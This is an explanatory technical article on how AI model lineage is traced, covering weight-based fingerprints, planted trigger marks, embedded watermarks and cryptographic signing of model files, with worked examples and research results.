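# Intrinsic fingerprints and issued credentials for tracing AI model lineage

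## What it means for one model to descend from another

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Weights are stored in ordinary files, so anyone who has the files can copy them, train them further and publish the result under a new name. HUMAIN M3, an Arabic-language model that the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN released in September 2026, has 428 billion weights. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported in *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) that HUMAIN first promoted its model as a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters noticed that its size matched that of a model by the Chinese company MiniMax, also named M3, and the man who had announced the release then confirmed that HUMAIN had developed its model from MiniMax's.

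A model's lineage is the series of models whose learned weights it inherited, in order. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held 3.27 million of them in November 2026, according to Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*. Uploaders there may name a parent model, but *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% did, and Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that nobody verifies the names. Ritch compared 101 of these labels with the models' weights. Two named a parent that looked no closer to the model than an unrelated one, and a few other models were closer to another relative than to their labeled parent. Most of the labels matched the weights, so missing labels leave a larger gap in the lineage record than wrong ones.

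An investigator who wants better evidence than a label can compare traits the models acquired in training or check for something the developer issued on purpose, such as a hidden mark or a cryptographic signature.

### How developers make one model from another

Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them over a large body of text until the model predicts that text well. Fine-tuning trains existing weights further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) writes fine-tuning as θ′ = FT(θ, D, c), where θ is the old weights, D the new data, c the training settings and θ′ the resulting weights. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 32, so that the model takes up less memory. Pruning deletes weights, neurons or whole layers that the model can do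 without. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually by averaging. If a weight is 0.20 in one parent and 0.30 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.25. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, without copying the teacher's weights.

An invented family of models shows how these relationships fit together. A company pretrains a base model, Alder, and publishes it. A law firm fine-tunes Alder on contracts to get Alder-Law, and a software house fine-tunes it on program code to get Alder-Code, which makes the two models siblings. A hobbyist averages the siblings' weights into Alder-Mix, then quantises Alder-Mix into Alder-Mini, which fits on a laptop. A start-up sends Alder-Mix a few million prompts, keeps the replies, and trains a new model, Birch, on them from random starting weights. Birch is the only descendant whose weights don't derive from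 Alder's, and the start-up didn't need Alder-Mix's files to train it.

Spanner, Ritch's measure, quantifies these links by comparing only the models' weights. It gives an angle from 0, for models whose weights are the same except for rearrangements that don't change their replies, to about 1.57, for models with nothing in common.

| Pair of models | Weights inherited? | Pairs measured | Median distance |
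|---|---|---|---|
| Copy quantised to 8 bits, and its original | yes | 1 | 0.020 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | yes | 59 | 0.141 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | yes | 32 | 0.146 |
| Distilled student and the model it started from | yes | 11 | 0.478 |
| Model pruned to narrower layers, and its original | in part | 3 | 1.056 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | no | 4 | 1.568 |
| Independent models from different labs | no | 2,625 | 1.568 |

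By this measure, a student is as far from its teacher as from any unrelated model. This result comes from only four pairs, because several of the teachers were closed models whose weights Ritch could not read, but it is what one would expect from the definition of distillation.

Merging also means that a model family isn't always a tree. Alder-Mix has two parents, and a family in which branches rejoin is a network. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* excludes merged models for this reason, which leaves out many models. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that they make up roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

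### What counts as derived

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of research on tracing language models, gives the definition that best suits this subject. A suspect model is derived from a source model if it inherits "a substantial portion of its learned parameters" (its weights) and, as a consequence, its behaviour. The definition applies whether the suspect's maker downloaded the weights honestly or stole them. Alder-Mini is therefore derived from Alder, but Birch is not, however closely its replies resemble those of Alder-Mix.

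Model names can obscure this, because many developers distil into a model that already exists. DeepSeek, for example, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by taking the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and training them further on replies from its own R1 model. Shao and colleagues classify each of the seven distilled models in their test collection by the model whose weights it started from, so this one belongs to the Qwen family even though its name begins with "DeepSeek".

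Researchers define descent differently. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had annotators record the ancestry of heavily downloaded models. Their instructions agree with Shao and colleagues that a derived model takes another model's weights and then trains, quantises or merges them, and that sharing an architecture or code is not enough. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead relies on the parent that uploaders name on Hugging Face and counts distillation as a way of deriving a model. Detection rates from these works therefore may not be comparable. The definition also matters politically, because American labs accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models while American developers build on open Chinese ones, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. A definition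 based on weights would count an American model fine-tuned from Chinese weights as a descendant, but not a Chinese model trained from scratch on an American model's replies.

The definition is weakest at the word "substantial", which it does not quantify. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice-president, Lee Robinson, as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. That figure doesn't measure the share of weights that came from Kimi, and Cursor's training still began from Kimi's weights. Such training can move a model far from its parent. Across nine pairs in which a developer had continued pretraining an existing model, Ritch measured a median distance of 1.441,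 most of the way to the distance between unrelated models. Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from the larger Llama-3.1-8B and then distilled at length, was 1.565 from its parent.

Descent can mean that a model's training began from another model's weights, or that its weights still closely resemble the other's. Usually both are true. After heavy retraining, only the first is true, and a test of resemblance may miss a descent that the developer has openly documented.

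### Two routes to showing descent

An intrinsic fingerprint is a trait of a model's weights or behaviour that nobody planted. It might be the spread of the numbers in each layer, or the pattern of the model's replies to a fixed list of questions. Shao and colleagues describe extracting the trait from the source model, then checking whether the suspect model yields a similar one. This produces a similarity score. To interpret it, an investigator needs a reference set of models with known ancestry, whose scores show the typical range for related and unrelated pairs. The method works on models already in circulation because the developer does not have to prepare anything in advance.

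An issued credential is anything a developer deliberately attaches to a model to identify it. It can be an embedded mark, which is a secret signal that the developer trains or edits into the weights. In a common form, the marked model answers a secret prompt, called the trigger, with a prearranged reply, and the developer later tries the trigger on a suspect model. The credential can also be a signed record, which is a cryptographic signature over the model's files or over a statement of how the developer made the model. A key or signature decides the result of the check, rather than a measure of how similar two models are.

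A developer must embed a mark before releasing the model, because copies already downloaded will never carry a mark added afterwards. Shao and colleagues add that embedding a mark takes computing time and may make the model slightly worse. A signed record leaves the weights unchanged, but it is separate from them, so anyone who republishes the weights can omit it. Something similar happened to an ordinary licence file in March 2026. According to 凤凰网, the Japanese group Rakuten built its Rakuten AI 3.0 on weights from DeepSeek and released it with DeepSeek's licence replaced by its own. Rakuten added an acknowledgement after developers found the entry "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file.

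Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same division in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, calling the two sides similarity-based attribution and keyed verification. They note that similarity-based attribution generally gives probabilistic conclusions and no cryptographic guarantee.

The literature uses its terms inconsistently. Liu and colleagues give the example of a trigger with a prearranged reply, which one paper calls "instructional fingerprinting" and another "backdoor watermarking". Shao and colleagues use "fingerprint" only for traits that nobody planted and call every planted signal a watermark. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, use "fingerprinting" for both and divide it into intrinsic and invasive types. They explain that the word originally meant only methods that leave the model unchanged, but researchers who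 planted triggers to prove ownership began using it for their work too.

Xu and colleagues sort methods by purpose, so they use the same name for planted triggers and natural traits, which both identify a model. Shao and colleagues sort them by whether anyone altered the model. Sorting by alteration is more useful for tracing lineage, because whether a model was altered determines what an investigator can still do after its release. It also prevents a common misreading, in which readers take a paper reporting that "fingerprints" survive fine-tuning as evidence about natural traits when it may have tested only planted triggers.

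"Watermark" also has two meanings. An output watermark marks the text a model generates with a statistical bias that the holder of a key can detect, whereas an embedded mark identifies the model itself.

### Access and error

White-box access means an investigator can read a model's weights. Black-box access means they can only send prompts and read replies, as with a paid online service. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box level for services that expose some internal information. Intrinsic fingerprints and issued credentials can both be checked with either white-box or black-box access. An investigator who has the model's files can measure its weights or verify a signature. Without the files, they can compare replies or try a trigger.

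Tests of either kind can report an unrelated model as related or miss a real descendant. The false positive rate is the share of unrelated models that a test reports as related, and the true positive rate is the share of real descendants that it correctly reports. For a similarity score, lowering the threshold raises both rates. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate, typically at 1%, and measure the true positive rate.

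Shao and colleagues tested eight fingerprinting methods on 1,937 pairs, formed by pairing each of 13 source models with each of 149 suspect models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best method that used model weights identified 99.2% of the descendants, while the best that used only replies identified 35.6%.

Even a 1% false positive rate can flag many models wrongly. Ritch counts about 442,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. If an investigator compared one source model with all of them, and nearly all were unrelated to it, the test would wrongly flag about 4,400. Bin Adil and Aamir, who built a public scanning tool, consider a false accusation worse than a missed descendant, so they accept more misses to avoid it.

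### Who needs to know, and what they ask

Licensors need to know a model's lineage to enforce their terms. Xu and colleagues describe two cases from 2024. The makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after admitting that they had built it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without credit, and an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an internal Mistral model online. Licence terms can also erode without any one party being responsible. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial ones towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licences require that derivatives stay open).

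Buyers want to know what they are paying for. Cursor's customers did not know the origin of Composer 2 until users spotted references to Kimi and Cursor confirmed it. Nobody had broken a licence, since Moonshot's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), described the use as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

People tracing a defect or an unsafe behaviour need to consider the widest range of descendants, since a fault in a base model may reappear in everything built from it. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of one base model, Qwen-2.5-7B. A definition of descent based only on weights may be too narrow for this purpose. The makers of Apertus, an openly released model, pretrained smaller versions on the outputs of one with 8 billion weights. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that the smaller models closely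 match the larger one's profile, including its weakness at mathematics and at following instructions. The team also reused the larger model's fine-tuning recipe, so training on its outputs may not fully explain the resemblance. A safety investigator would still want to know about this link, which is harder to trace than inherited weights.

All of these people need to know whether a fingerprint or credential will survive the fine-tuning, compression and merging that models ordinarily go through. They also need to know whether someone can forge it, either to claim a model they did not make or to attribute a model to the wrong parent, and whether the developer can replace it once an adversary has learned it. A developer can issue a new credential, although copies already released keep the old one. Replacing an intrinsic fingerprint is harder.

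## Marking and signing a model before release

Suppose the company behind Alder, the invented base model, wants to recognise Alder's descendants after it publishes the weights. It picks a secret, trains or edits it into the weights, checks that the model still works, and stores what it will need to prove its claim later. Xu and colleagues list five properties of a good mark: the developer can read it reliably, it does little harm to the model, it survives later changes, outsiders find it hard to detect, and unrelated models don't show it by accident.

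These properties conflict. An unrelated model will hardly ever produce a bizarre reply by accident, but a bizarre reply is easy to notice, and training a model to give one damages the model more. Much of the work since 2024 has tried to reduce this conflict.

The company has to store a list of prompts and replies if it uses triggers, or a key and sometimes the original, unmarked model if it uses a hidden watermark. It should also be able to show that it chose the secret before release, since anyone can pick out an odd reply afterwards and call it a mark.

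### Secret prompts with prearranged replies

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early way to fingerprint today's text-generating models. The researchers made ten triggers by mixing classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random entries from the model's vocabulary, then adding the word "FINGERPRINT". They paired every trigger with the same reply, ハリネズミ (Japanese for "hedgehog"). For each trigger they added five ordinary instructions with normal answers, to keep the model from producing nonsense, and trained it on the resulting 60 examples. To check a suspect model, the developer sends it the triggers and sees whether it gives that reply.

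In the first versions, training all the weights on nonsense lowered scores on standard benchmarks. Training only the embedding layer, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into numbers, lowered them further. It helped to train the model only to produce the reply, not to predict the trigger's random characters, and to place each trigger inside an ordinary-looking chat request. The researchers also checked whether the marked models revealed the secret unprompted, and found the reply in only one sentence in 8,000 texts, 2,000 from each of four models.

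Someone who hosts a stolen model can evade ownership tests by filtering out prompts that look like gibberish. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 mini to pick out ownership tests from ordinary messages. It caught the nonsense triggers and their replies while wrongly flagging fewer than 3% of the ordinary messages, but it caught no triggers written in natural English.

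Natural triggers bring the quality problem back. An earlier type of mark might pair a sentence about proteins with a reply about Le Corbusier's architecture. The model then has to give a high probability to a continuation that it previously gave almost none, and the training needed for that spills over into its other answers. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, found that quality dropped significantly beyond 256 marks of this type. They proposed replies that are uncommon but sensible, and named their method Perinucleus sampling after the region of a cell just outside the nucleus. It works as follows:

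1. A language model writes the beginning of an English sentence that starts with a common word. This is the trigger, and it is 16 tokens long.
2. The developer asks the model that will carry the mark how likely each possible next token is, and ranks the tokens from most to least likely.
3. Starting from the top, the developer adds up the probabilities until they reach 0.8. The tokens counted so far are the nucleus.
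4. The developer picks one of the next three tokens at random, and that token becomes the reply.

If the most likely tokens after a trigger have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.12, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, the first three add up to 0.82 and form the nucleus. The reply is then one of the next three tokens. For a real trigger about proteins that "play a vital role", the chosen reply was "as", and the model continued with "enzymes in the body". Across all the marks, the unmarked model gave the chosen reply an average probability of 0.014.

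The developer then trains the model on the pairs, with two precautions. After each training step, the software moves the weights three-quarters of the way back towards their original values. A quarter of the training data is text that the original model wrote, which reminds the marked model of its normal behaviour. Nasery and colleagues put 1,024 marks into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and measured its average score on six benchmarks:

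| How the developer chose replies | Precautions | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | no | 43.5 |
| At random | yes | 55.8 |
| Perinucleus | no | 58.0 |
| Perinucleus | yes | 61.1 |

Each change helped on its own, and the two together did best. With both, Nasery and colleagues fit 24,576 marks in the same model without a significant drop on these benchmarks. But the precautions make the marks weaker, and more of them disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model further.

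Because the replies are sensible, an unrelated model may give one by chance. The developer picked each reply at random from three candidates and kept the choice secret, so no unrelated model can be expected to match more than a third of them. If the developer tries M triggers and claims the model when at least m replies match, then

false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²),

where k is the number of candidates, here 3. With 10 triggers and 6 matches the limit is 0.24, which is useless as evidence. With 100 triggers and 60 matches, the same proportion, it is about 7 in 10 million. This is a worst case, and most of the unmarked models that the researchers tried gave the chosen replies a probability well below 0.1. In their tests, 10 triggers were already enough to separate marked from unmarked models fairly well.

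Having thousands of marks helps in two other ways. Testing a trigger on someone's service reveals it to the operator, who can then block it, so the developer needs spares. A developer can also give each customer a copy with its own set of marks, so that a leaked copy can be traced to that customer. This would have been useful to Mistral after its 2024 leak. An intrinsic fingerprint can't do this, because identical copies have identical traits.

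Customers working together could defeat individual marks by sending every prompt to all their copies and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. To prevent this, Nasery and colleagues gave each mark to a random selection of copies. Their experiment used 2,048 copies, each with a 24.3% chance of receiving any given mark. With 2,048 marks in total, three cooperating copies would share about 29 (2,048 × 0.243³), which comparing the copies does not expose. The developer scores each copy by counting how many of the marks seen in the replies it contains. All three cooperating copies contain the 29, while any other copy contains about 7 of them. With more than 2,048 marks, or about 500 per copy, the developer almost always identified at least one of the cooperating copies.

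### A watermark that appears only in French

A trigger depends on the model giving one exact reply, and later changes to the model can easily stop it from doing so. Gloaguen and colleagues instead trained models to watermark whatever they write in one domain, which was French in their main experiments. Their mark is an output watermark that appears only under a secret condition.

The watermark comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model produces each token, a random number generator seeded with a secret key and the preceding tokens splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, so anyone with the key can reproduce the split. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ. If a red token has a probability of 0.9 and a green one 0.1, δ = 2 multiplies the green token's odds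 by 7.4 and raises its probability to 0.45, while δ = 4 multiplies the odds by 55 and raises the probability to 0.86. If the red token had started at 0.9999, the green one would reach only about 0.005 even with δ = 4, so the watermark acts mainly where the model has more than one likely next token.

To test a text, the holder of the key sorts the vocabulary again at each position and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. The test compares the count with what chance would give:

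z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, an unmarked text would have 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If 80 are green, z = 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Under the normal approximation, about one unmarked text in two million would score that high.

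That figure is too optimistic, even if every token is independent, because the normal curve only approximates the true odds. An exact binomial calculation for 80 or more green tokens gives about one in 450,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that the z-test produces more false positives than it should. The exact calculation is strictly valid only if the software decides each token's colour independently, whereas the original watermark fixes the size of the green list.

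Repetition is a larger problem. When a phrase happens to contain many green tokens, each repetition counts the same chance result again. If the 200 tokens were a 50-token passage appearing four times, only 50 would be independent, 20 of them green, and z would be 2.4. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore remove duplicates before counting.

The watermark is normally a step in the software that runs the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave that step out. To put the bias into the weights, Gloaguen and colleagues made a frozen copy of the model. On French text, they trained the model to match the frozen copy's probabilities with the green bias added. On other text, they trained it to match the frozen copy's ordinary probabilities and penalised any increase. The trained model uses too many green tokens in French and behaves almost as before elsewhere.

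The developer checks a suspect model by sending it 1,000 French prompts, joining the replies, each up to 200 tokens long, and computing one z for the combined text. Pooling the replies makes a faint signal detectable because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If someone's changes to the model have left 26% of tokens green, against 25% by chance, z is 0.3 over 200 tokens, which is indistinguishable from chance, but 10 over 200,000 tokens. A host who knew that the secret was French could block French prompts, but would lose French-speaking users.

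Researchers disagree about how much this mark harms the model. Gloaguen and colleagues marked three models and found that each model's average accuracy across eight benchmarks fell by at most 0.01. The larger losses on single benchmarks were mostly in the smallest model. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, reproduced the method on Llama-3.1-8B and asked the marked model to respond to 500 creative prompts in French. Accuracy on the French benchmark fell only from 0.64 to 0.61, but perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a separate reference model, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. An AI judge's average grade for the writing, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 7.76 to 3.73. They also found that what the earlier paper reported as perplexity was actually the average uncertainty over the next token.

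Two of the critics, Nasery and Oh, had also worked on the rival Perinucleus method, but rivalry is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Multiple-choice benchmarks are a poor test of how a model writes. Five of the six benchmarks behind the Perinucleus result are also normally multiple-choice, so they could miss a loss in writing quality. However, marks tied to single sentences should affect far less of a model's writing than a watermark on a whole language.

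When Hwang and colleagues reduced δ from 4 to 2, they could still detect the mark after every change to the model that they tried, but perplexity was more than double that of the unmarked model. With δ = 1, the mark became too weak to detect reliably. They got better results with a "near-tie" rule, which boosts a green token only if its score is close to that of the model's first choice. For example, a green token with a probability of 0.35 gets the boost when the first choice has 0.40, but one with 0.10 generally doesn't when the first choice has 0.90.

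Marking only near ties leaves fewer green tokens to count, and with the stricter settings a single 256-token reply was too short for detection. That would be a serious fault in a watermark meant to identify individual texts, but a developer testing a model can pool many replies. In two settings on Llama-3.1-8B, near-tie marks raised perplexity by 2% and 4%. Giving the same bias to randomly chosen green tokens with the same total probability raised perplexity by 11% and 25%. The developer has to keep the unmarked model, because finding the near ties in a suspect model's replies requires running it on them.

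Hwang and colleagues count a mark as detected when the z-score exceeds 4, which should happen with unmarked text about 3 times in 100,000. Testing every text-generation model on Hugging Face would still produce about 13 false alarms.

### A secret number in the model's internal representations

A developer can mark a model without noticeably changing its replies. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) hides a secret number, usually 64 bits long, in the way a model represents facts it already knows. It uses one fact for each bit, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The model represents "Paris" internally as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. For each fact, the developer randomly chooses two perpendicular directions, one for 0 and one for 1. A small edit to the weights turns the arrow for "Paris" towards the direction for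 the chosen bit, while the model still answers "France". Dai and colleagues reason that the mark should survive when someone adapts the model, because that person will want to keep the model's knowledge.

With white-box access, the developer reads each bit by checking which of the two directions the arrow is closer to. With black-box access, the developer looks for small shifts in the scores of certain tokens. Fine-tuning also shifts those scores, so the developer first measures the general drift on a separate set of prompts and corrects for it. The method misread between 5% and 16% of the bits in five models without this correction, and at most one bit in 64 with it. The black-box check works only if the service returns numerical scores for tokens, not just text.

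If each bit read from an unrelated model is like a coin flip, the chance that all 64 match is 1 in 2^64, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. Dai and colleagues recommend claiming ownership only when every bit matches. That rule is too strict for black-box checks, since in their own results one bit was wrong in three of the five models even after the correction. Allowing one error makes an accidental match 65 times as likely, but the chance is still only about 1 in 3 × 10^17. Dai and colleagues also suggest error-correcting codes, which add spare bits that let the developer repair small errors.

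Dai and colleagues call the effect on quality negligible, which is fair for short marks. Across 15 benchmarks, scores differed from the original model's by an average of 0.022 with 64 bits and 0.058 with 512. With 512 bits, the difference on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to was 0.151. A developer who only needs to identify its own model has little reason to use more than 64 bits.

### Signing the files

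A signed record starts with a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A tiny change to the file gives an unrelated hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

To sign a model, the developer hashes each of the model's files, lists the hashes next to the file names, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, hash their own copy of the files, and compare the results with the list. If a single byte has changed, the hashes differ and the check fails, so people who download the model can detect damaged or tampered files.

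This strictness is a drawback for tracing descent. When the law firm fine-tunes Alder, it produces new weight files, and Alder's signature fails on Alder-Law exactly as it would on an unrelated model. A failed check therefore gives no evidence about ancestry. The law firm can also sign Alder-Law with its own key, and that signature will pass even if it contains no reference to Alder.

Users also need to know whose key they are trusting. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties signatures to accounts that people already have. The developer logs in with a company email account, for example, and a certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the account to a temporary key. The software records the signature in a public log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The log shows when the signing happened, and a company can monitor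 it to spot signatures that someone else has made in its name.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, has adapted this system to models. In April 2025 it released version 1.0 of its model-signing software, which it developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The software puts the list of hashes and the signature in a small file beside the weights. It also works with ordinary keys, for companies that don't want to use the public log. NVIDIA began signing the models in its NGC catalogue in March 2025.

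Someone has to sign a statement to record a model's descent. In-toto, an open standard for such statements, identifies a product by its hash and attaches signed claims about how it was made. SLSA defines a format for listing everything that went into a piece of software. A statement for Alder-Law would give the hashes of its files as the output and the hashes of Alder's files as an input, along with the training data and settings. Anyone who has Alder can hash it and confirm that it is the parent named in the statement.

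These statements can record relationships that are hard to detect in the weights. A statement for Alder-Mix could list both of its parents, and the start-up behind Birch could name Alder-Mix as Birch's teacher. With a chain of such statements, a reader could trace Alder-Mini back to Alder without measuring similarity.

The weakness is that whoever made the derived model has to supply the statement. A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement can still be false or incomplete. A company that wants to hide its model's parent can sign a statement that leaves it out, or sign nothing. Lying is harder if the training service writes and signs the statement automatically, as SLSA's stricter levels require for software, because the customer can't edit it. But the customer can still hide the parent by uploading its weights under a different name.

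### What each credential costs

Issuing a credential costs little next to training a model. The larger differences are in what a check requires.

| Credential | Work to issue it | Work to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense triggers (*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*) | Under a minute on one graphics processor, for a model with 13 billion weights | About ten prompts |
| Perinucleus marks (Nasery and colleagues) | At most 40 passes over the marks, usually only a few | Ten prompts or more |
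| French watermark (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Further training on French and other text | 1,000 prompts, about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices |
| Near-tie watermark (Hwang and colleagues) | Further training on French and other text | 1,000 prompts, then running the unmarked model over the replies |
| 64-bit number in representations (Dai and colleagues) | About five minutes | Reading the model's internal numbers, or token scores from a service that provides them |
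| Signed files | Hashing every file, about 16 GB for 8 billion weights at two bytes each | Hashing every file again |
| Signed statement of descent | Recording the inputs during training | Checking the signature and the parent's hash |

The developer also has to keep an embedded mark's triggers, keys or chosen facts secret for as long as the mark is in use. Each trigger the developer tries on a suspicious service may be unusable afterwards. With signing, the developer has to guard only one private key, or an account if they use Sigstore. The rest is public, so anyone can check a signature any number of times without weakening it.

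## Taking a fingerprint from a model's weights

With white-box access to both models, an investigator can compare their weights directly. The work has four steps:

1. Load both checkpoints, which are saved copies of the models' weights. Read the number and width of the layers from the configuration files, and convert quantised weights back to ordinary numbers.
2. From each model, compute a quantity that stays the same when someone rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers.
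3. Pair each layer of one model with its counterpart in the other. Some methods also pair the units inside the layers.
4. Compute a similarity score, and compare it with the scores of models of known ancestry.

### Why descent leaves a trace

Fine-tuning changes the parent's weights in small steps, so the new weights usually stay fairly close to the parent's. Ritch compared Qwen3-1.7B with the base model that Alibaba trained further to make it, and found that a typical weight matrix had changed by 9.4% of its size. Lighter fine-tuning changes the weights much less. Eight models on Hugging Face name Qwen3-1.7B as their parent but differ from it by 9.5% and from the base model by only 0.09%, so they almost certainly came from the base model.

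Models trained separately don't end up with similar weights, even on the same data. The Pythia project trained one of its models twice from the same random weights, the second time on nearly the same text with duplicates removed, and published checkpoints from both runs. On Spanner, Ritch's distance measure, unrelated models are about 1.57 apart. The two Pythia runs were 0 apart at the start, 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 after 143,000. Even the resemblance from a shared starting point therefore fades if the models diverge early in pretraining.

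The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and later steps are smaller. In the Pythia runs, the squared distance between a saved copy and the finished model was almost proportional to the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps. This fits the small distances for fine-tuned models, since developers normally fine-tune at a low learning rate.

### Same answers, different numbers

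A transformer, the design behind most current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Each position in the list is called a hidden unit. Every layer takes the list as input and adds an update to its values. The attention part of a layer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. A feed-forward block then processes each token's list separately.

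The order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Anyone can shuffle them without changing the model's outputs, provided they also shuffle the matching rows and columns of every matrix that reads or writes those units. Rotating the list of units, so that each new unit is a mixture of the old ones, can also leave the outputs unchanged. So can offsetting changes to the query and key weights in attention, because the model only uses their product. For example, if a query weight is 6 and a key weight is 2, doubling the first and halving the second still gives 12.

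*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reports the effect of reordering the hidden units of OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model. The absolute changes to its query weights added up to about 2.7 million, but its output scores moved by less than 0.0001. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with those of a reordered copy. Their cosine similarity was 0.04, on a measure that gives 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and about 0 for unrelated lists.

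Singular values are one quantity that such rearrangement leaves unchanged. They measure how much a matrix stretches space along its main perpendicular directions. A 2×2 matrix has two, σ₁ and σ₂, determined by two equations: σ₁² + σ₂² equals the sum of the squared entries, and σ₁ × σ₂ equals the absolute value of the determinant.

| | Original matrix | After swapping the rows and the columns |
|---|---|---|
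| First row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Second row | −1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Sum of squared entries | 10 | 10 |
| Determinant | 4 | 4 |
| Singular values | 2.83 and 1.41 | 2.83 and 1.41 |

Swapping rows or columns only moves the entries around, so the sum of squares stays at 10. Each swap can change only the sign of the determinant. The squared singular values must therefore add up to 10 and multiply to 16 in both versions, which makes them 8 and 2. Comparing the matrices entry by entry, however, gives a cosine similarity of (2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 0, as if they were unrelated. Swaps and rotations leave the singular values unchanged in matrices of any size.

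### HuRef and the use of tokens as a common reference

*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early fingerprint for language models that uses two scores. The first is the cosine similarity of the weights, which fails if the hidden units are reordered. The second compares the models through the tokens they share, so it works even when their hidden units don't correspond. HuRef takes a few thousand tokens and multiplies a product of weight matrices, such as query times key, by those tokens' embeddings on both sides. The result is a table with one row and one column per token, in which any shuffling of the hidden units cancels out. HuRef builds three such tables for each layer it uses and compares them between models. It also converts the tables into pictures so that people can see the resemblance, hence the name, which is short for "human-readable fingerprint".

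Heavy retraining weakens both scores. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 on about 500 billion more tokens. Tang and colleagues compared CodeLlama-7B with Llama-2-7B and measured 0.53 on the first score and only 0.02 on the second, where unrelated models average 0.003.

Published figures for the first score also conflict. For Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues report 0.0098, taken from an earlier paper. Tang and colleagues measured 0.508, and *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.505. The two newer figures agree and are probably right, so the older one makes HuRef look worse than it is.

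### Singular values and eigenvalues

Wang, Ma and colleagues' method, GhostSpec, needs neither tokens nor prompts. For each layer it multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix and the value matrix by the output matrix, then computes the singular values of both products. It can't use the query matrix alone, because the paired changes inside attention alter that matrix's singular values. The product is safe. If someone multiplies the query weights by any invertible matrix C and makes the compensating change to the key weights, C cancels:

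(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

GhostSpec keeps the largest singular values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and calculates the average squared difference for each pair of layers, one from each model. An alignment procedure then matches the layers in order so that the total difference, plus a penalty for each skipped layer, is as small as possible. This lets an investigator compare two models after someone has added or deleted layers.

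Singular values also change little under modest training. By Weyl's inequality, a change to a matrix can't shift any of its singular values by more than the size of the change. In a preliminary test on the four separate attention matrices, the average distance from Llama-2-7B was 0.0002 for four of its fine-tuned descendants and 0.0183 for four unrelated models.

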